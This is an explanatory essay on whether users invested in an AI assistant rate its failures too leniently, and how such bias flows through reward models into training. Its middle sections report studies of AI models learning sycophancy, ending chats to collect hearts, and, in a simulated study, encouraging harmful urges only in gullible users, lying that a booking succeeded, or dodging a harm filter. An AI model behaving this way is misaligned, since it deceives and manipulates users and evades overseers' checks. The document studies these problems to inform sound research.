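# Do invested users understate AI failures? Commitment bias in human feedback

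## How user ratings train AI models, and which users count as invested

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's opinions of the assistants' answers. Some of these opinions come from paid workers who compare answers, and others come from ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button while using the product. These users vary widely in how invested they are in the assistant. Some signed up last week, while others have used it daily for a year, pay a hundred dollars a month for it, recommend it to colleagues, or feel something close to friendship for it.

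Psychologists call it commitment bias when having chosen or invested in something changes how a person judges it. If the bias affects people who rate AI models, the users who know a product best may also understate its failures, and a company that trains on their ratings may reinforce those failures. Testing whether this happens requires some understanding of how ratings are used in training.

### From a rating to a trained model

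A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. It can then continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages that usually follow. First, developers fine-tune the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Next, human raters compare different responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model. The reward model scores a response to a prompt by estimating how much the raters would like it. Finally, the developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

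In that last stage, the assistant generates far more responses than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead of human raters. If the raters favored long answers or a confident tone, the reward model can consistently give such responses higher scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that a preference label "is not a direct measurement of output quality"; it records what one person preferred under particular conditions. They focus on annotators under emotional strain and offer a hypothesis and a way to audit for it rather than data, but their point about labels applies to any condition that biases many raters in the same direction.

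*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail, the one behind Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators read a description of the character and the conversation so far, then ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were. A ranking of two responses is called a pairwise preference. Even though the reward model was in commercial use, it matched the annotators' preferences only roughly. A late version agreed with them on about 75% of pairs from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from conversations the annotators held themselves, where guessing would give 50%.

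Thumbs data are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in a deployed product. Unlike paid raters who compare responses, these users see only one response, have had no training in how to judge it, and decide for themselves whether to rate it.

Meta has also trained on heart emoji reactions, which are similar to thumbs data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to build a reward model that predicts whether a response will receive a heart. They combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the heart score a substantial weight, hearts from live users rose by 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so training had taught the model to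 end conversations as an easy way to get hearts.

Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with the thumbs-up. Their users tended to skip it after a clarifying question and press it at the end of a chat, when saying thank you or good night. After a failed experiment, the team stopped optimising the chatbot directly against predicted thumbs ratings and used them only to help rank candidate training examples. Paid comparisons remained the main reward.

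Ratings can also affect a product when nobody trains on them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tests each promising new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage before deciding whether to release it. If these users rate too leniently, a flawed model could be released even if its training data were unbiased.

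Sycophancy is the best-known fault that human approval can encourage. It is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has measured it in conversations where people ask for personal guidance. Its classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. According to a passage from Anthropic's 2026 write-up, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 9% of these conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The share was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

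### How much human feedback still counts in 2026

Developers now train AI models on more than human ratings. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's earlier models and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. It also lists interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, subject to users' privacy settings. That entry covers interactions in general and gives no figure for ratings. Anthropic trains Claude towards a written specification, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as playing "a crucial role" in the process. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company pays crowd workers to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and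 colleagues (2026) agree that training has moved well beyond human feedback, but judge that such feedback "continues to play a central role".

The balance depends heavily on the task. A computer can test a program by running it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its model mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor also turns the behaviour of real users into rewards, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code or the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It can release a retrained model every five hours. Users don't have to submit ratings, but a loyal user who keeps a mediocre edit or phrases a complaint gently still biases the rewards.

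Social conversation has no objective test comparable to running a program. Nie and colleagues call this a basic difference between the two fields, since useful assistants have benchmarks and verifiable rewards while companions have only subjective aims. This suggests a problem, because human approval probably counts most in the products that users are most likely to grow fond of.

### What counts as investment

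An invested user is someone who has put substantial time, effort or money into an AI product, publicly endorsed it, or grown fond of it. One example is a freelance programmer who has worked with the same coding assistant for eight months. She has written pages of instructions about her style, connected the assistant to her code and calendar, and upgraded to the expensive plan. She has also praised it in a talk to other freelancers and given it a name, and she would be sorry to lose it.

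She has all five forms of investment, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Eight months of use may have made her protective of the assistant, but it will also have taught her where it tends to go wrong, which should make her a better critic. The effort of setting it up might lead her to value it more, a tendency psychologists call effort justification. She also has a sound reason to stay, because she would have to repeat the setup with a rival. She could stay for that reason and still rate every bad answer harshly.

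Paying for a model can also affect ratings in either direction. Someone who spends a hundred dollars a month may want to believe the purchase was worthwhile, or may feel entitled to complain. A user who has publicly endorsed a model has her reputation at stake, but a thumbs-down is private, so she might still give one even if she would never admit in public that she was wrong.

Affection, or attachment, is the form of investment least like ordinary consumer loyalty. It means an emotional bond with an AI system, shown for example by distress at losing it. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, collects several signs of attachment, including a 2024 finding by Laestadius and colleagues that some users of the companion app Replika felt obliged to care for the bot or appease it. Unlike a printer customer, a user who feels this way has a motive to spare the bot a bad rating.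 The paper also describes users who, when a chatbot seems to forget its past self, try to win it back with laborious prompting or paid memberships. In such cases affection leads to effort and spending, so researchers will find the forms hard to separate in practice.

Users of the personal agents of 2026 invest in them in several ways at once. They can name their agent in OpenAI's Dots and connect it to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Both Dots and Meta's rival Muse can access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). OpenAI spent the autumn refining Dots with subscribers on its $100-a-month plan, whom it called "really eager early adopters", before opening them to the $20 plan in December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Much of the early feedback therefore came from people who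 had already paid a good deal, and it may have been either lenient or the most demanding feedback OpenAI could get.

### Five ways a failure goes missing

Suppose the programmer asks her assistant whether a scheduling library adjusts for daylight-saving time. The assistant wrongly says yes, without hedging, and when the clocks go forward in spring, her client's reminders go out an hour late. The company that makes the assistant never receives a thumbs-down, and this could be for several quite different reasons.

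She may not have noticed the error, since everything worked on the day of the answer, and she might even have pressed thumbs-up. User approval is a poor way to detect this kind of error. Han and colleagues found that users often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and that the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

Or she traced the bug to the answer and forgave it. She thinks the assistant has been right a hundred times and one slip does not deserve a bad mark. That is a reasonable view of the product over eight months, but it gives a false rating of that one answer, and the training uses it as a rating of that answer.

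She might instead have blamed herself or the company. Perhaps she decides that her question was vague and spends an evening improving her instructions. Perhaps she suspects the company of quietly switching her to a cheaper model, and gets angry at the company without thinking any less of the assistant. In both cases she knows that something failed, but she doesn't hold it against the model.

She may also have known exactly what went wrong, fixed the code and told nobody. Most people give no feedback most of the time. Only about 0.1% of the Meta AI messages that Han and colleagues studied received a heart. Missing ratings do little harm if they are spread evenly across good and bad answers and all kinds of user. Otherwise, they lead to participation bias, a distortion that arises because some users, or some experiences, are more likely to produce a rating. Loyal users might keep quiet about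 failures to protect a product they like, or report more of them because they want the product fixed.

Finally, the person who would have complained may have already left, like another freelancer who got a similar wrong answer in his first week and cancelled. In Han and colleagues' data, when the share of thumbs-down feedback on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This is only a correlation, but over months such departures would raise the average rating even if no one changed their mind.

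Only some of this is commitment bias. Forgiveness and misplaced blame count if the investment caused them. Failing to notice a mistake counts if fondness made her check less carefully, and staying silent out of loyalty also counts. The other freelancer's departure doesn't count because it distorts nobody's judgement, though it leaves the same gap in the data.

### Bias or taste

Users' ratings may also leave no failures out, because users may value what a reviewer would call a failure. The programmer likes short answers without caveats, while an annotator working from a guideline might mark the same answers as overconfident, and neither is making a mistake. Cheong and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the heaviest 1% of users wanted a chatbot's voice and personality to stay consistent, while casual users did not mind changes. If heavy users give lower ratings after a change of tone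 that casual users ignore, the two groups want different things, and a company that adjusted the ratings to remove the gap would be overriding what its most frequent customers want.

Some ratings are hard to classify because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would still approve on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations in which users risked handing too much of their judgement to Claude, and they allow that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A user who would still want an assistant to decide for her after a month's reflection is expressing a preference, but if she would regret it, her rating has misled the company about her interests.

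The daylight-saving answer is easier to judge because it fails by the programmer's own standard, which was that reminders should arrive on time. Cases like this are known failures, meaning that someone has established the failure independently of the user's rating. They offer the cleanest test of the bias because the rating can be checked against them.

The question is whether investment makes people penalize known failures less, and whether that difference affects the model trained on their ratings. High ratings from invested users can't answer this alone, because those users may simply rate everything higher. Suppose casual users give good answers an average of 4.2 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.2. If invested users give 4.7 and 2.7, they show leniency, a general upward shift, but they still rate wrong answers two points lower than good ones. If they give 4.7 and 4.0, the gap is only 0.7.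 Their failure sensitivity, which is how far a rating falls when a response contains a failure, is then much lower than that of casual users. Investment would have to lower failure sensitivity in this way for the answer to be yes.

Answering yes also requires evidence that investment caused the gap in ratings. People who commit to a product may already have been lenient raters, or may use it for tasks where its errors matter less. The best evidence would come from experiments that assign investment at random, or from following the same people as their investment grows. If invested users lowered their ratings after a failure as much as other users did, that would count against the hypothesis. If they lowered them more, that would suggest that experience makes users stricter. The bias would distort training only if it remained after invested users' ratings were combined with those from other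 users, paid annotators and automatic checks.

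## How biased ratings change what a model learns

A rating shapes the assistant mainly through the reward model, so the effect of a biased rating depends on how developers turn ratings into scores. The usual method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every response gets a score, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

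P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Developers start with raters' preferences and adjust the reward model until its score gaps make those preferences as likely as possible. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, the odds are four to one and the gap is about 1.39.

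The formula assumes that a single set of scores lies behind everybody's judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk relax this by letting the scores depend on the state s that a rater is in:

P(A beats B in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(s) − b(s))))

The rater's state, s, originally described stress in annotators, but it can equally stand for how invested a user is. The reward model has no access to s. It is trained on comparisons from raters in every state and must fit one score per response to all of them.

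### Leniency cancels, lost sensitivity does not

In the earlier example, casual users gave good answers 4.2 stars and wrong answers 2.2. Suppose for simplicity that a star is worth one point of score. Casual users will then prefer the good answer 88% of the time. The lenient users, who gave 4.7 and 2.7, will do exactly the same, because their extra half star appears on both sides of the subtraction and drops out. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the general point: comparisons fix a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

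The users who gave 4.7 and 4.0 rated the good answer only 0.7 points above the bad one, so they prefer it in just 67% of comparisons. Adding a constant to their ratings can't correct this, and the reward model will learn a smaller penalty for the failure.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a statistical model by Ferrara and colleagues in which each evaluator has a bias that distorts their judgement of an item's quality according to the group it belongs to. If the group is "answers containing a failure", a bias in its favour amounts to reduced failure sensitivity. Other variants in the same review instead give each rater a level of competence that affects all their judgements. This seems a poor fit for invested users, who might judge clarity and tone as well as anyone and be lenient only about mistakes.

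Leniency also cancels out only if it applies to both responses. If a user compares her usual assistant with a rival and recognises her assistant by its style, her fondness for it raises her opinion of only that response.

### Where leniency still matters

A thumbs-up rates one response on its own, so the rater's leniency can't be canceled out by subtracting the score of a second response. The standard way to describe single ratings is a Rasch model, which psychologists use to separate the difficulty of an exam from the ability of the people taking it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people and AI models who rate summaries from 1 to 5. The log-odds of a summary getting a particular rating rather than the one below it equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, with further terms for the criterion and the step on the scale. A lenient rater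 has low severity, which raises the odds of a higher rating for every summary they rate.

When users rate with thumbs-up or thumbs-down, leniency can look like reduced sensitivity to failures. For example, a user of severity 0 approves of a good answer (quality 1) 73% of the time and a flawed one (quality −1) 27% of the time, a fall of 46 percentage points. If she becomes two points more lenient and nothing else changes, she approves of the good answer 95% of the time and the flawed one 73%, a fall of only 22 percentage points. Judged by thumbs-up rates, she would seem to have become about half as sensitive to failures. The fall in log-odds is two points in both cases, so log-odds are the safer measure.

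Single ratings also tend to reflect the rater more than the response. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) asked workers to score individual responses from 1 to 5, then tried to predict the scores from the text and from the workers' mouse and eye movements. The predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers suspected that some workers tended to give high scores and others low ones, and noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. They then asked workers to compare each response with the previous one, but this introduced a new bias, since 70% of the answers favoured the current response.

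A reward model can learn from responses labelled individually instead of compared in pairs. Han and colleagues took an open set of paired comparisons, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs, and the difference became marginal above 100,000 examples. But every label originally came from a comparison, so any leniency had already cancelled out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model would learn as well from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users who differ in how easily they approve.

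Such differences do most harm when lenient users also use the product differently. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions on Meta AI clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. If the people who chat with an assistant for company are also its fondest users and most generous raters, a reward model trained on heart reactions would associate companionable replies with approval, with no way to separate the effect of the replies from the effect of who received them. It might then score a companionable tone highly in answers to all users.

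Comparisons between models have the same problem if the models have different users. Suppose a company first offers a new version to its keenest subscribers, who rate everything half a star higher than other users do. The new version will look half a star better than the old one even if the two are identical. Assigning users to versions at random removes this particular error.

Leniency does little damage when all raters are equally lenient and the training method uses only the differences between ratings. In a rough parallel, the 2026 study *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained reward models on graded preference labels and found their performance "remarkably stable" when the labels were systematically shifted. Randomising the labels hurt performance more. The models scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of the labels randomised, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them randomised.

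### Why more ratings do not help

When a company has hundreds of millions of users, many individual quirks in their ratings average out. If one user is harsh in the morning and another is generous after lunch, their errors go in opposite directions and matter less as ratings accumulate. A bias that many users share doesn't average out, because it shifts their ratings in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this as a formula. If f is the share of ratings that come from people in the altered state, and δ is how much that state raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer, then the overall preference moves by f × δ, regardless of the number of ratings. For example, if a fifth of ratings come from such people and each is 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score gap moves from zero to about 0.12.

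When raters resemble one another, the bias also becomes harder to measure, though no larger. In the same paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in a cluster, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real pipeline.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result about "hidden context", which is anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. A user's investment would be an example. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response beats the alternatives. Each comparison records which response someone preferred but not how strongly, so many mild preferences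 can outweigh a few strong ones.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. This makes it slightly more useful to most customers and much worse for the students who need the money. The harm occurs even though every customer gives honest feedback, because most of them are well-off.

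### When invested users rate more often

With only two answers, the Borda count favors the one that wins more than half of the comparisons. For example, the programmer's earlier question about daylight-saving time might get one answer that is correct and plain, and another that is wrong but warm and encouraging.

In this invented example, 70% of users are uninvested and prefer the correct answer 80% of the time. The other 30% are invested and prefer it only 40% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the correct answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of comparisons. The result changes if invested users rate more often:

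| How often invested users rate, relative to others | Their share of all ratings | Wins for the correct answer | Fitted score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 4 times | 63% | 55% | 0.19 |
| 7 times | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 times | 81% | 48% | −0.10 |

When invested users rate four times as often as other users, the score gap between the correct and flawed answers falls by three quarters, even though no one has changed their mind. This removes most of the signal that trains the reward model to favour the correct answer. Above seven times, the flawed answer scores higher, although 70% of users still clearly prefer the correct one.

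The reversal depends on invested users preferring the flawed answer more often than not, which could easily be false. If they preferred the correct answer 60% of the time, they would still be less sensitive to the failure than other users, but the correct answer would win at least 60% of comparisons however often they rated. Lower sensitivity to failure narrows the correct answer's lead, but only a preference for the flawed answer can reverse it. Invested users could also rate less often than others, which would reduce their influence. If they rated a quarter as often, the correct answer would win 76% of comparisons.

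When a topic gets few thumbs-down, a company usually can't tell from its thumbs data whether the answers are good or whether they are bad and users seldom complain. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) treats this as a missing-data problem, in which whether a user leaves a rating depends on what the rating would have been. When feedback is sparse, many combinations of answer quality and willingness to rate fit the same counts equally well, so telling them apart requires some information from outside the ratings.

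### Corrupted labels in a real reward model

The arithmetic so far describes an ideal reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first checked how firmly people hold the preferences they report, then trained real reward models on deliberately corrupted labels.

Fifty online workers each chose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. On some trials they then explained their choice on a new page that showed only the response they had picked. In four trials each, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead. The workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped-in response wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the worker praised it as specific and accurate. About a fifth of all the explanations drew on the swapped-in response like this. Another third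 still matched the original choice, so those workers remembered something of it even though they didn't object.

The study suggests that raters would seldom catch a mistake in their own labels. It does not imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the workers had made their choices. Unlike in ordinary annotation, the workers also had to write explanations and could no longer see both responses side by side.

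Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% to 50% of pairs. Wu measured the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in a separate test set. Swapping about 16% of pairs halved this gap in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with two billion parameters took about 33%. Reward models are usually checked by the share of test pairs they rank correctly. For the smaller model, that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of pairs swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

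The Bradley-Terry formula explains the mismatch. If raters prefer one answer to another 80% of the time and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, that answer still wins 62% of comparisons. Its score advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but it still ranks first, and the accuracy measure depends only on the ranking. Random swaps move every preference towards 50% but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are swapped.

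Random swaps are therefore a poor imitation of commitment bias, because they affect all pairs equally, while commitment bias would shift ratings in one direction and mainly affect answers with failures. As the daylight-saving example showed, such a shift can change which answer wins. It could also be harder to detect. Wu tested the models on clean labels, but if a company used some of its users' ratings as a test set, those ratings would contain the same bias, and a reward model that had learned to prefer the flawed answer would be scored as correct.

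Another of Wu's tests comes closer to the case of invested users. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal. The smaller model then disagreed with its clean counterpart on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the same number of clear-cut pairs produced disagreement on 23%. Real errors are probably also more common on close calls, because *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Choosing between a warm wrong answer and a dry correct one is likely to be a close call too, and fondness for the assistant could be enough to make a user prefer the wrong answer.

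Label errors also led to worse choices when Wu used the reward models to pick responses. In this method, called best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. With clean labels, the chosen answers improved as N grew to 64. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Wu did not run full training. Commercial reward models are also much larger than these, so they may tolerate more errors.

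Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem, because users can sway the judges too. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the nine seemed to rely on rereading the reasons they had written. Without these reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When a user instead urged the judges to reconsider a choice, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Still, the result is a reason not to show the judge a loyal user's defence of an answer.

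### From biased scores to a flattering assistant

A small error in the reward model's scores can cause a large change in the assistant's behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work this out for an idealised version of the final training stage. If bias raises one response's score advantage over another by Δ, it multiplies the odds of the assistant producing that response rather than the other by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The shift of 0.12 from the 53-to-47 example multiplies the odds by 1.13 when λ is 1. When λ is 0.1, the weaker penalty gives the score much more influence, and the same shift multiplies the odds by 3.3.

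Shapira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their main result is that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores. For light training, this condition is met when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that depends on "mixed pairs", where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response average above zero across these pairs, the reward model favours agreement and light training makes the assistant more sycophantic.

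Because the average is over log-odds, near-unanimous preferences count heavily. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so plainly wrong that raters reject it 99% of the time. The average is then about −0.09, so training reduces sycophancy even though raters mildly favour agreement in most pairs. Now suppose loyal users among the raters lower that rejection rate to 90%. The average becomes +0.15, and training increases sycophancy. These figures are invented, but they show how reduced sensitivity to failures could matter even when 90% of raters still reject the worst answers.

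Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, while the reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts. Choosing the best of N responses increased sycophancy where agreement scored higher and reduced it elsewhere. The bias may also be weaker in commercial models. Sharma and colleagues found that a standard Anthropic preference model neither strongly rewarded nor discouraged responses that took over a user's judgement.

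Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since an independent annotator may not share the user's misconception. This bears directly on product feedback, because thumbs ratings nearly always come from the person who asked. An invested user may have a stake in the assistant as well as in the answer. The paper does not test this.

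They also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic. Applying it requires a reliable detector of such agreement, though, and the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Different answers for different users

The daylight-saving example assumed that everyone gets the same answer, so uninvested users' ratings can outweigh the rest. That protection weakens if the assistant can tell users apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama 3 8B, an early open model, and simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

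In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a small group, with profile descriptions such as "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist", rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the profiles did not call the users gullible. The other 98% of users' ratings did not prevent it because, when reward depends on the user's context, a model can get the highest reward by giving each group the answer it likes.

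Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the resulting model and the original when 2% of users were susceptible, presumably because the test prompts contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples did little to stop it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in one where the chatbot was supposed to book travel and the booking tool failed, the model trained with the filter learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to flag, instead of learning to lie that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter.

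Williams and colleagues simulated their users and wrote the susceptibility into the simulation, so their experiment didn't measure how many real people reward harmful answers, or whether growing attached to an assistant makes someone more likely to. But the result does mean a company can't dismiss the bias merely because few users have it. A personal agent with access to someone's emails and calendar would have far more evidence of whether they're susceptible than the short profiles in this experiment provided.

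## Escalation experiments: do people overrate what they chose?

The calculations so far assumed that some users judge an assistant's failures leniently. Psychologists have tested a similar idea since the 1970s. They call it escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing support for a failing course of action because one chose it or invested in it. Most of their experiments measure how much money people put into a failing project. A few measure how people rate someone they picked, which is much closer to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

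### Staw's failing division

Research on escalation of commitment began with an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, which *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes and repeats. Staw asked 240 undergraduates to imagine running the finances of a company with two struggling divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or sunk deeper into loss while the other division did the opposite. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two.

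Students who had made the first choice gave that division more of the new money than students who had inherited the choice, by 0.49 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. Students also gave the division more after it had failed than after it had recovered, and this gap was larger among those who had chosen it themselves. Leniency alone would not produce that pattern, because it would add the same amount whatever the results.

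Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, describe the two best-known explanations for escalation. Staw's explanation was self-justification. People invest more to prove themselves right, because abandoning the division would mean admitting a mistake. This idea comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. The other explanation draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. A manager who made the first investment sees a loss of her own and gambles to recover it, while her successor has no loss to recover.

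Persisting may also be reasonable. The division's results in these experiments are disappointing but seldom hopeless, and five bad years do not prove that the sixth will be bad. Nobody can say what the right second investment would be, so researchers compare people who chose the division with people who inherited it.

Even that comparison has a weakness. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008) offered a new interpretation based on people's initial preferences. People who choose a division almost always prefer it, whereas many who inherit one would have picked the other, so the two groups differ in their preferences before anything goes wrong. People who chose an AI assistant and people whose employer chose it for them differ in the same way.

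The explanations have different implications for ratings. Someone protecting her self-image has a motive to describe the failing division as better than it is. Someone gambling on a recovery, or sensibly waiting for more evidence, can describe the division accurately and still invest in it. Likewise, a user who keeps paying for an assistant because she expects it to improve can still describe its current performance accurately.

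### What survived replication

Dhanda and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with 400 online participants, after registering their plan in advance. On average, participants gave the previously funded division these amounts, in millions of dollars out of 20:

| | After recovery | After failure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the division | 11.49 | 8.41 | 3.08 |
| Participant inherited the choice | 9.02 | 6.99 | 2.03 |

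Choosing the division had nearly as large an effect as in 1976, at 0.41 standard deviations. But the effect of failure reversed. Participants gave less money to a failing division than to a recovering one, and those who had chosen the division cut their support at least as sharply as those who had inherited it, though the difference between the two cuts could easily be chance. If these amounts were ratings, the people who chose would be more lenient but no less sensitive to failure. That kind of leniency cancels out when a reward model learns from comparisons between two answers by the same assistant.

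Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did not find even the leniency. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to successful divisions, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The sample gave the study a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. If writing the justification helps commit people to a choice, leaving it out could explain the result. It would also suggest that a user who has publicly defended an assistant is more at risk of bias than one who has simply subscribed.

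Other attempts have also had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition in which people had chosen a division and seen it fail. They observed no escalation. Depending on personality, participants either cut the division's funding or split the money about equally. Białek and colleagues list earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. In its atlas of replications, the open-science group FORRT classes a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as a mixed replication of Staw's original paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

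In 1992 Simonson and Staw reported that people escalated less when they had to answer for how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. That fits self-justification theory, since answering for the outcome gives people more to defend. But FORRT's entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists a two-study replication from 2021 as failed, although the second study put stronger pressure on participants than the original had.

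The older literature gives more support for escalation. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed it in a 2012 meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and again in 2018. Such reviews can overstate an effect if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find it, and Białek and colleagues still call for large new replications. But the plain responsibility effect has good recent support. Schultze and colleagues found it in three experiments with between 164 and 204 students each. Students who had chosen the failing division gave it €1.4 million to €2.8 million more, out of €20 million, than those who had not. Because every participant saw the division fail, the results can't show whether choosing it made them less sensitive to failure or just more generous to the division whether or not it failed.

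Money already spent may influence people as well. The sunk-cost effect is a tendency to continue with something because of what has gone into it and can't be recovered. Białek and colleagues cite doctors who persist with a failing treatment that they would not start in another patient with the same symptoms, and a study in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had spent time, effort and money on it. But the effect is inconsistent. In a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios and did the reverse in a task that measured their actual behaviour. It is therefore risky to infer from a survey how a $100-a-month subscription affects a user. Even people who continue with something because of sunk costs may not rate it highly.

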